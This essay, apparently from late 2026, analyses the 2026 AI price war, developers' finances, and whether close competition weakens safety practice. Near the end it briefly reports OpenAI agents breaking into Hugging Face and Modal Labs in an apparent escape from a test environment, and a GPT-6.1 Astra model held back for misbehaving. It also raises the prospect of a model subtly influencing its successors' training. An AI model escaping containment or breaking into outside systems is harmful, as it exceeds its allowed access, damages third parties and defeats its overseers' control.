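When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. GPT-5, a far better model, cost $1.25 and $10 in August 2025. The price of a given level of capability fell even faster. In Aigazine's comparison of two OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, an early version of o3 scored 75.7% at $200 per task, and GPT-5.1 scored 72.8% at 67 cents per task about a year later.

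That 300-fold drop is an extreme case, because it covers only one test and starts from an expensive preview model. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives a more ordinary figure. It estimates that GPT-5.6 Luna matched the leading models of a year earlier at about 6% of their cost per task, which is still a 17-fold fall in a year.

DeepSeek started the first round of price cuts in China in May 2024, when it offered its V2 model at about $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. Within weeks, Alibaba and Baidu had cut their prices sharply or made some models free. In January 2025 DeepSeek priced its R1 reasoning model at $0.55 and $2.19, about one twenty-seventh of what OpenAI charged for o1. According to Woolf, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 and $0.28 in April 2026, the same as V2 two years earlier, though it was a much stronger model.

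In November 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*), two-thirds less than it had charged for earlier Opus models (The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds*).

Then flagship prices rose. OpenAI charged $2.50 and $15 for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and doubled both prices with GPT-5.5 in April (Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026)). In June, Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5 at $10 and $50, twice as much as Opus. The venture capitalist Tunguz argued in *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (2026) that developers cut prices when money is plentiful and they want market share, and raise them when money is tight and they need cash.

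Many people expected prices to keep rising. May Habib, who runs the AI company Writer, predicted in March that developers preparing to go public would raise prices "because they have to" (Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI*).

But customers were already objecting to their bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported on June 2 that Altman had called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Ten days later, Semafor reported AI's first price war. Fable cost roughly 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4, and some companies were saving up to 95% by using the best models only for complex tasks and open ones for most of the rest.

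### The price war of 2026

The first price cuts came with new models. On June 26, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in three sizes, named Sol, Terra and Luna from largest to smallest. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. On June 30, Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 at a temporary discount, which it made permanent in August.

On July 30, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%. The cuts came only three weeks after GPT-5.6's general release, whereas price cuts often come months after a launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). On August 21, OpenAI extended the cuts to Sol, with a promotion to run until at least November 21. Sol's input price fell by 20% and its output price by a third, based on the old and new prices listed in *Sol now costs over 20% less* on OpenAI's developer forum.

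Anthropic then launched Fable 5.1 on September 1 at the same input and output prices as Fable 5, but cut the price of cached input by 75%, from $1 to $0.25.

The table lists prices per million tokens, taken from the two companies' announcements and Woolf's timeline of them. The last column is the cost of a coding session with 20 million cached tokens, 200,000 new input tokens and 100,000 output tokens.

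| Date in 2026 | Model | Input | Output | Cached input | Coding session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | $1.00 | $27.00 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 | $0.50 | $14.00 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 | $6 | $0.10 | $2.80 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | $0.50 | $13.50 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 | $0.56 |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | $20 | $0.40 | $10.80 |
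| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $0.25 | $12.00 |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $1.00 | $27.00 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 | $6.80 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.20 | $5.40 |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.10 | $3.40 |

On September 22, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna 90 minutes after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, according to The News International's *OpenAI cuts API prices in half for GPT-6 Sol, Luna models* (2026). OpenAI could have changed its prices in that time but could not have prepared a model, so both companies must have been planning cheaper models already. Each said it was passing savings on to customers. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that OpenAI credited better caching and inference (running a trained model).

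Nolan points out that the timing was awkward, because about ten days earlier both chief executives had called for developers to pace the frontier together. But a company could in principle make such modest releases while pacing the frontier.

On September 29, a week after releasing GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.1 Sol. Woolf considers the earlier model's performance a disappointment. OpenAI kept input and output prices the same but halved the price of cached input to 5% of the price of new input, the same discount as on Opus 5.5.

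Google joined the price competition with an introductory offer. It priced Gemini 4 Argon at $2 and $10 until November 30, the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, and scheduled a rise to $4 and $20 on December 1, the same as Opus 5.5 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026)). Some of the autumn's low prices may therefore be temporary.

Even during the price war, the best available model became more expensive. OpenAI's flagship cost $2.50 for input in March and $10 in September. But the price of a given level of quality fell. By the end of July, Luna matched GPT-5.4's score on one index at about one-thirteenth of its token price, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*. Woolf also cites data from Vercel, which routes requests to many developers' models. By October, the average cost per token on Vercel was 43% of its April level,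 but customers' total spending had risen.

### Why cached input matters so much

At June prices, the coding session costs $14.00 on GPT-5.6 Sol ($10.00 for cached input, $1.00 for new input and $3.00 for output). It costs $6.80 on Opus 5.5 ($4.00, $0.80 and $2.00) and $3.40 on GPT-6.1 Sol ($2.00, $0.40 and $1.00).

More than 98% of the tokens in this session are cached, which is typical of coding agents. Cached input therefore makes up 71% of the June bill, even though each cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one. This is why the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 reduced the session's cost so much, from $27 to $12. The prices of new input and output did not change.

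The table leaves out OpenAI's surcharge for caching new input. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI bills text at 1.25 times the normal input rate when it first enters the cache, according to the launch announcement quoted by Willison (2026). Caching all the new input in the session would add 25 cents to the $14.00.

### How list prices can mislead

The coding session's cost is based on the same number of tokens for every model, but models differ a lot in how many they read and write to finish a job. At list prices, the session costs less than half as much with Fable 5.1 as with GPT-6 Astra. Yet in Artificial Analysis's September tests, Fable 5.1 cost more than twice as much per task. If nothing was cached and the two models had a similar mix of input and output, Fable 5.1 must have used at least 2.3 times as many tokens. With as much caching as in the coding session, it must have used about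 five times as many.

In OpenAI's comparisons of GPT-6 Sol with Claude Opus 5, how much cheaper Sol was depended on the task. Sol's list prices for input, output and cached input were all 60% lower. OpenAI reported that Sol's cost per task was also 60% lower on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, but about 80% lower on a computer-use test and 91% lower on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows (*OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026)). Sol therefore used less than a quarter as many tokens as Opus 5 on AutomationBench, assuming both models used a similar mix of input, output and cached tokens. OpenAI chose the tests and the effort settings, so these figures probably overstate Sol's advantage.

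Effort settings control how long a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* estimates that the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work, partly because it uses fewer tokens. This saving applies at the default effort, but at maximum effort Opus 5.5 costs more than Opus 5, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). A customer who always chooses the highest setting could therefore pay more after a price cut.

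The same caution applies to GPT-6.1 Sol. 24/7 Wall St.'s *GPT-6.1 Sol delivers near-flagship intelligence at a quarter of the cost* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis found Sol scored one point below Astra at slightly less than a quarter of the cost per task. If both models used the same number of tokens, Sol would cost at most a fifth as much as Astra, so it probably needs more tokens.

Many customers don't pay list prices, because they have negotiated discounts or pay a fixed monthly fee. When OpenAI cut Luna's and Terra's prices in July, subscription prices stayed the same, but using those two models used up less of a subscriber's allowance.

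### What caused the cuts

There are three common explanations for the price cuts, and each predicts a different pattern. If OpenAI and Anthropic were mainly competing with each other, each should have cut prices in response to the other's moves, and their margins should have shrunk. If competition from open-weight models was pushing prices down, the deepest cuts should have been on the models that open ones can most easily replace. If serving models had simply become cheaper, prices should have fallen about as much as costs, leaving margins unchanged.

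The July cuts fit the open-weight explanation best. OpenAI cut the price of its smallest model by 80% and its middle one by 20%, and left the price of its largest unchanged. Woolf observes that on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost, Luna would have done worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro without the cut. In August, Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) linked the price war to customers moving to Chinese models. But Luna also had closed-weight competitors. Google had just released new Flash models, and Grok 4.5 cost the same as Luna had before the cut, according to Axios.

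Later price changes look more like direct responses to a rival. In July, Anthropic priced Opus 5 just below GPT-5.6 Sol. Four weeks later, OpenAI cut Sol to $4 for input and $20 for output, making it cheaper than Opus 5 for every type of token. Anthropic then set the same input and output prices for Opus 5.5, and OpenAI halved its own the same day. A week later, OpenAI matched Anthropic's discount on cached input.

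Serving costs fell, but the published savings are much smaller than the largest price cuts. OpenAI reported that Sol rewrote some of its own serving software, which helped reduce serving costs by 20%, and ran experiments that raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that Sol found calculations that could be done in advance, skipped or run in parallel. Even if the two gains were separate and compounded, they would lower costs by only about 30%.

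The savings OpenAI quantified are too small to explain an 80% cut in Luna's price. Either OpenAI had other savings, or Luna's old price was far above cost, or the company accepted a much smaller margin. Developers don't publish their serving cost per token, so outsiders can't tell which it was. The price of an unchanged open-weight model would be a useful check. Many companies compete to host such models, so a fall in what they charge would be a good sign that serving had become cheaper for everyone.

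Cheaper serving also doesn't lower prices by the full saving unless competition forces developers to pass it on. In a simple textbook model where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a monopolist passes on half of any cost saving, while equally good rivals pass on all of it. If the cost of serving a million tokens fell from $2 to $1, a monopolist would cut its price by 50 cents and the rivals would cut theirs by a dollar. The most likely explanation for the price cuts is that cheaper serving made large cuts affordable, competition from open-weight models forced developers to make them on small models, and rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic spread them to larger models.

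### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic's results for July to September 2026 are the best evidence of how the price war affected a developer's finances. The figures below are from Nolan's account of the company's updated listing documents.

| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
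| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in three months, after growing 144% in the previous three. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), the company blamed its loss mainly on short-term computing power, which cost $5 billion. It also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Its adjusted margin excludes that charge and share-based pay.

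Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. That is only 3.5% of revenue, but nearly all of it would have been profit. If customers had used Claude just as much at the old prices, the adjusted margin would have been about 18%. Some would probably have used it less, so the true effect was smaller.

The third quarter also covers very little of the price war. Fable 5.1's cheaper cached input applied for only the last thirty days of the quarter, and Opus 5.5's prices for only the last nine. The fourth quarter will be a much better test of how the price war affects developers' finances. Anthropic needs usage to grow quickly just to keep revenue level, because a customer who moved the coding session above from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 now pays half as much for it.

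OpenAI began from a weaker position. In 2025, it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, these figures come from accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. Nearly half of OpenAI's costs were payments to Microsoft. In March 2026, before the price war, Axios reported a projection that OpenAI would burn $14 billion in cash that year, up from $8–9 billion in 2025.

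### Spending commitments

By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, with payments running until 2045. It expects to pay another $150–175 billion for computing beyond this total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

According to MarketWatch, Anthropic owes $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027 and about $378 billion more by the end of 2030. The first sum is slightly more than a full year's revenue at the third quarter's rate, but Anthropic can cover it with its $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The later payments average $116 billion a year. Revenue would have to rise by about 70% from its current level just to equal them, leaving nothing for staff or other expenses.

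Revenue growth of 70% is not a demanding target for Anthropic, whose revenue grew 47% in one quarter, but it will be harder to reach if prices keep falling. If the average price per token halves, Anthropic has to sell 3.4 times as many tokens to increase its revenue by 70%.

OpenAI has committed to spending about $600 billion on computing by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware, and missed important revenue targets early in 2026. That commitment is about 46 times its revenue for 2025, the year before the price war.

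Such contracts can lead to lower prices. A developer that must pay for chips whether or not it uses them gains from any customer who pays more than the electricity costs. Scarce computing capacity has helped keep prices up so far, but if the new data centers open faster than demand grows, developers with idle chips will have a strong reason to undercut each other.

### Whether thin margins starve research and safety

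Low prices do not appear to have slowed frontier research, though any such effect should be visible by now. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicted that Anthropic would put cost efficiency ahead of new capabilities in Claude Code in the near term. Anthropic did become more efficient, but in November it also released Fable 5.2, which led the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month.

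Investors' money explains much of this. OpenAI and Anthropic received 74% of all venture capital invested in February 2026, according to Crunchbase data cited by Axios. As long as investors are willing to pay for future profits, current margins only loosely limit research. A loss of investor confidence would therefore matter far more than another price cut, although a long price war could cause such a loss.

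Price cuts may affect the supply of chips for research before they affect its funding. If serving a request takes 40% less computing power but customers send twice as many requests, the developer needs 20% more chips to serve them and may have to take some from research. But more efficient serving also reduces the computing power that the developer's own research agents need. OpenAI says its models now help find further savings, so work done to compete on price can also speed up research.

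There is less evidence about safety work, but the cheaper models did go through substantial testing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that METR and another outside group tested the model before release, and that it had the best results so far on the company's main test of model behavior. It was also the first Opus model with safeguards of a similar class to Fable 5.1's. These are the company's own claims, and they don't show what share of staff or computing power went to safety. But they count against the idea that a developer in a price war will drop its most visible precautions.

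Falling prices also create more safety work. When a model nearly as capable as the flagship costs a fifth as much, far more people can afford to run it for long periods, including people who want to misuse it. A safeguard that fails once in a million requests will fail ten times as often if requests grow tenfold.

### Whether price cuts lead to earlier releases and more fundraising

A model loses its value quickly in a price war. By the end of September, a developer still charging June's price for GPT-5.6 Sol would have been charging four times OpenAI's price for a better model. Releasing a new model is one way to avoid this, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days, which suggests that it felt some urgency.

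A developer can also try to keep its customers by cutting the price of its existing model, which needs much less safety testing than releasing a new one. OpenAI cut Sol's price in August, about two weeks before it released GPT-6 Astra. If a developer has healthy margins, a discount can give it time to finish testing its next model. It can't do this once its margins are gone, so price competition probably hurries developers more in its later stages than at its start.

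Despite the competitive pressure, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, when it was ready to sell, because it had misbehaved. The company released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol instead (Schenck, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*). This is one company's decision, but it came in the busiest week of the price war. Having a cheap, nearly equivalent model to offer customers in the meantime must have made the delay less costly for OpenAI.

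The claim that price competition makes developers raise more money is harder to test, because they were already raising enormous sums. OpenAI agreed to its $300 billion computing contract with the software company Oracle before the summer's price cuts, so the price war can't have caused it. Developers expected demand to grow and wanted the chips to meet it.

Price competition favors large, long-term commitments to computing capacity. Anthropic expects its own dedicated infrastructure to replace expensive short-term capacity, and a developer that pays less for computing can charge less without losing money. But developers have to spend capital on this infrastructure years before it brings in revenue, and the thinner their margins, the more of that capital has to come from investors and lenders.

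Those commitments make it more expensive to slow down. Anthropic's payments for the year to September 2027 average $5.8 billion a month, and most of them are probably due whether or not it has a new model to sell. A delay of a few weeks for testing costs little by comparison, because customers keep paying for the existing models. A pause long enough for cheaper rivals to catch up would cut the revenue Anthropic needs to pay for its chips.

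## Whether a narrow lead makes developers less careful

Developers consider their rivals when they decide how careful to be, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all written this into their safety rules. It is much less clear that a narrow lead makes them careless. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in 2026 while rivals were close. The main experiment on the subject provides stronger evidence that people copy a rival's shortcuts than that their position in the race matters.

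### A race between paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people recruited online and asked each to play a company in a race for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the expected length was nine rounds.

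Players earned experimental money, worth £2 per 100 units. In each round they got 1 unit each if both played safe and 2 each if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other 0.6. Whoever had taken more steps at the end won 100 units, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

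These rules give tied players a strong incentive to take risks. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 60%. Two players who always play safe earn 59 units each. If one makes a single unsafe move and the other doesn't respond, the first wins the whole prize with only a one-in-fifteen chance of a setback, and can expect about 103 units. The other gets 8.6. The second player can restore the tie by also making an unsafe move, so one unsafe move encourages another. If both play unsafe in every round, each can expect only 27 units.

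Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also predicted that players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would affect how often they played unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players in both groups chose the unsafe move about 56% of the time.

The researchers later added a third group with a maximum risk of 10%, which played unsafe 64% of the time. That difference is hard to interpret because the players' backgrounds also differed between groups. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. Once the researchers adjusted for players' backgrounds, the difference in unsafe play was no longer statistically significant.

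They then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 players for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that players responded to their rival's last move. Among players who had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of playing unsafe next by about 90%. A player who would otherwise have played unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time.

The evidence on race position, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis included each player's opening move, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it didn't.

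The direction of the effect also depended on what the players had just done. When both had just played unsafe, the combined coefficients imply that leaders were slightly more likely to play unsafe again. In a simpler version of the analysis, which estimates one effect of position for all rounds, leaders also played unsafe slightly more. Perhaps reckless players get ahead by playing unsafe and then continue to do so.

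The response to a rival's move is more robust, but it also weakens in a preregistered statistical model that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout the game. In that model, the effect of a rival's unsafe move was less than half as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

### What the experiment implies about parity

Even if falling behind makes people reckless, a close race may be no more dangerous than an uneven one. Suppose two players are level and each makes an unsafe move half the time. If one gets two steps ahead, the larger of the estimates above implies that the leader's rate falls to 36% and the follower's rises to 64%, so the average is still 50%. Closing the gap would make the follower more careful and the leader less careful, without changing the total number of unsafe moves.

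Whether a narrow lead makes a disaster more or less likely depends on which developers could cause one. If only the winner's technology can cause a disaster, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a narrow lead is worse because the likely winner takes more risks. If any developer can cause one, narrowing the lead makes little difference. If followers are the main danger, a narrower lead reduces the risk.

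The experiment can't separate the effect of competition from that of the other rewards for playing unsafe. Every player had one rival and competed for the same prize, and an unsafe move always earned more money in that round. A comparison group playing alone, or for a smaller prize, would have shown how much the race increased unsafe play.

The result about copying is more useful for real developers. A developer that sees a rival cut its testing and suffer no harm may do the same, whether the rival is one month behind or six. Convergence could strengthen this effect if developers watch the companies that compete for their customers most closely, but the experiment didn't test that, because every player saw all of their rival's moves.

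### How far the players resemble companies

The players received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of at most £5. People may take risks with such small sums that they would never take with a company, so we can infer almost nothing from the 56% rate of unsafe play about how often developers neglect safety.

Companies have some reasons to be more careful than the players, who couldn't be sued or regulated, had no employees who might resign in protest, and had reputations that ended with the game. Companies also make decisions more slowly, with lawyers and directors involved. But a setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, while an accident with a frontier model could mostly hurt other people, so a selfish company has less reason for caution than the players had.

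Developers also rarely see each other's shortcuts. Players in the game learned after every round whether their rival had played safe, but a developer may not find out for months, if ever, how long a rival tested a model. It could therefore fail to copy a real shortcut, or respond to one that never happened.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Safety frameworks are developers' published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before they develop it further or release it. They are more direct evidence than the experiment because companies describe in them how their own caution depends on competitors.

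| Framework | How rivals can affect the requirements | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective |
| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Google may count weak safeguards on equally capable public models as a reason why its own release adds little risk | An internal review body must find the remaining risk acceptable |
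| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models only if it is clearly ahead or its close rivals are careful too | Its board and a separate oversight trust must approve a decision that relies heavily on the risks rivals already pose |

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. It says "we may adjust our requirements", but only if a rival releases a dangerous system. OpenAI must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It therefore can't use the clause just because a careful rival is close behind. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and of OpenAI's decision in the same update to stop requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation.

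In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google (2026) reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Someone who wants help with a cyberattack could already get it from one of those models. This argument works only when models have converged, because if one developer is far ahead, no other public model offers the same help.

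Two developers could also each cite the other's weak safeguards to justify their own. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective would prevent this if both developers had made it. Google limits the damage by not listing rivals' models among the factors for deciding whether safeguards are adequate on a model that could greatly speed up AI research. But it may still treat its protection against theft of such a model as adequate if that protection matches what others provide.

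Anthropic has changed its rules the most. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

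The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains more fully that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The new promises about delay apply to "highly capable" models. A model counts if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if progress has doubled in speed, probably because of AI, and seems likely to accelerate further. What Anthropic promises then depends on its rivals:

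- If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If competitors are close and there is strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
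- If competitors are close and even one of them is careless, Anthropic makes no promise to delay.

Convergence therefore releases Anthropic from a promise. This is the clearest written link between a narrow lead and less caution. The promise may lapse even before rivals catch up, because it depends on Anthropic having clear evidence that it is ahead, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

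A company that weakens a promise may still act as carefully as before. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and in July it wrote that it would strongly consider pausing even where the policy doesn't require it. But outsiders can't hold the company to a pause that the policy leaves optional.

### Why developers changed their rules

All three clauses were in place by mid-2026, after the leaders' public scores had moved much closer together. But models were also approaching the dangerous levels at which developers had promised to stop, and those promises had not constrained anyone while models were far below those levels. In April 2025, OpenAI said in its *Preparedness Framework* that its models' own limitations had so far made them safe to deploy in the areas it tracked.

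Anthropic was in a similar position before its rewrite. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". A company without rivals might also have wanted to loosen a promise that was about to constrain it, but it would have lost less by keeping the promise because its customers would have had nowhere else to go.

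Law may also have played a part. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. If regulators can hold a company to its published rules, its lawyers have a reason to make those rules more flexible, even if its rivals are far behind.

Some of the changes made the rules stricter. In April 2026 Google added lower capability levels, so that some precautions apply before a model becomes severely dangerous. Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months. If it cites the risks that other developers pose to justify going ahead, it has to explain how its models and precautions compare with theirs. In April it also let its oversight trust request outside reviews of the reports. The leading developers have published more about their risks, but they have also made fewer firm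 promises to stop.

### Shorter testing and late reports

In the best-known case of shorter testing, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

The timing fits the view that a narrow lead reduces caution. OpenAI's nearest rival took almost a year to match GPT-4, but by early 2025 DeepSeek was only about a month behind. However, between 2023 and 2025 OpenAI also began releasing models more often, each a smaller step from the one before, and its testers got better tools. These changes might have led even a company with no rivals to shorten its tests, though probably not to a few days.

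Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling that release experimental, and published the model's safety report about three weeks later. Outsiders therefore couldn't check the results before people began using the model, though the delay doesn't prove that Google skipped any tests.

Anthropic has admitted to smaller lapses. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, which could make the model look safer than it is. Anthropic then extended the interval between rounds to six months, because the shorter deadlines had led to rushed work. These lapses look more like the result of too little staff time than a response to a rival.

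In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, so that it no longer had to protect them against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The company said the main danger at this level came from many users getting past a model's safeguards, not from an employee stealing the model. That may well be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it, which invites suspicion.

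The longest-running scores of safety practice come from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and also funded Han's work. Its *AI Safety Index*, graded by a panel of outside experts, gave these marks:

| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |

All three companies' grades rose while their models were converging, which is evidence against the idea that closer competition makes every kind of safety practice worse. But the institute changed its criteria between editions, and such grades depend heavily on what companies publish. A developer could earn a better grade by publishing a fuller safety policy while giving its testers less time.

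### Cases of restraint in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios. Anthropic offered the model only to selected organizations. The company was under competitive pressure at the time, since OpenAI's best public model was well ahead of Anthropic's best public model by late April.

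Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public in April, which shows that falling behind does not always lead developers to rush. The company probably held the model back because it feared for its reputation. Criminals could have used Mythos to break into widely used software, and people would have known where they got it. Cost may also have contributed, since Mythos was probably larger than the Opus models and Anthropic was short of chips. The company could still use the model internally, so it kept some of the model's value.

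OpenAI's restraint in July followed an accident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* later described this as a pause in parts of its frontier development. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, about six weeks after it disclosed the break-ins.

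OpenAI had little choice but to pause something, because another break-in would have badly damaged its reputation and could have brought lawsuits and perhaps new laws. Competition may have contributed to the accident if the company hurried its security work, but an escape from a test environment could also happen to a developer with no rivals. The case is therefore better evidence that developers respond to visible failures than that they try to prevent them.

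The testing of Claude Opus 5.5 in September is weaker evidence of restraint. Nolan reported that Anthropic called its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, the most rigorous it had done. But Anthropic also claimed that Opus 5.5 performed at Fable 5.1's level, so it would have struggled to defend weaker safeguards than Fable 5.1's. Dario Amodei had also publicly called for slower frontier development shortly before the release, so careless testing would have been embarrassing.

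By November 30, Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks or more, from November to January, so that it could improve security first, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

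In mid-November, Anthropic's public lead over OpenAI was roughly six weeks of progress, so a training delay of this length could use up all of it. A developer that thought a narrow lead was too valuable to risk wouldn't have delayed training. But the delay may do less harm than it seems to, because a developer with finished models in reserve won't immediately fall behind in public and can use the idle training chips to serve paying customers.

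Anthropic also had its reputation to consider. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, links the announcement to growing criticism from AI safety advocates, who had once been the company's closest allies. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, but they should have fallen if investors had thought a six-week lead was very valuable. A single day's share price is weak evidence, though, because investors may have been reacting to something else.

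In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He also says that competition for staff can spread good practice. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

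This mechanism is plausible, because the leading developers recruit from the same small group of researchers. It could grow stronger as their models converge, since a researcher choosing between equally good laboratories can give more weight to safety. But Amodei has an obvious stake in the claim, and rivals may take an interest in a practice without adopting it. He also thinks Anthropic has more influence on its rivals when it is ahead, which gives a company that wants to set an example a reason to race.

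Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had already signed a petition that blamed "intense competitive pressure" for developers' inability to slow down on their own. These people see how decisions get made, so their testimony deserves some weight. But they are describing competition in general, and few of them could say whether a lead of six months instead of six weeks would have made developers more careful.

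Most of the examples of restraint also involve dangers, such as hacking, that outsiders could easily have traced back to the company. These examples are poor evidence of how developers treat dangers that nobody would notice for years, such as a model that subtly influences how its successors are trained.

### What data would show an effect of closeness

The most direct test would compare each model's testing time with its developer's lead at release. Testing time could be the number of days testers had the final version before customers did. If a narrow lead makes developers less careful, models with close rivals should get less testing than similar models without them.

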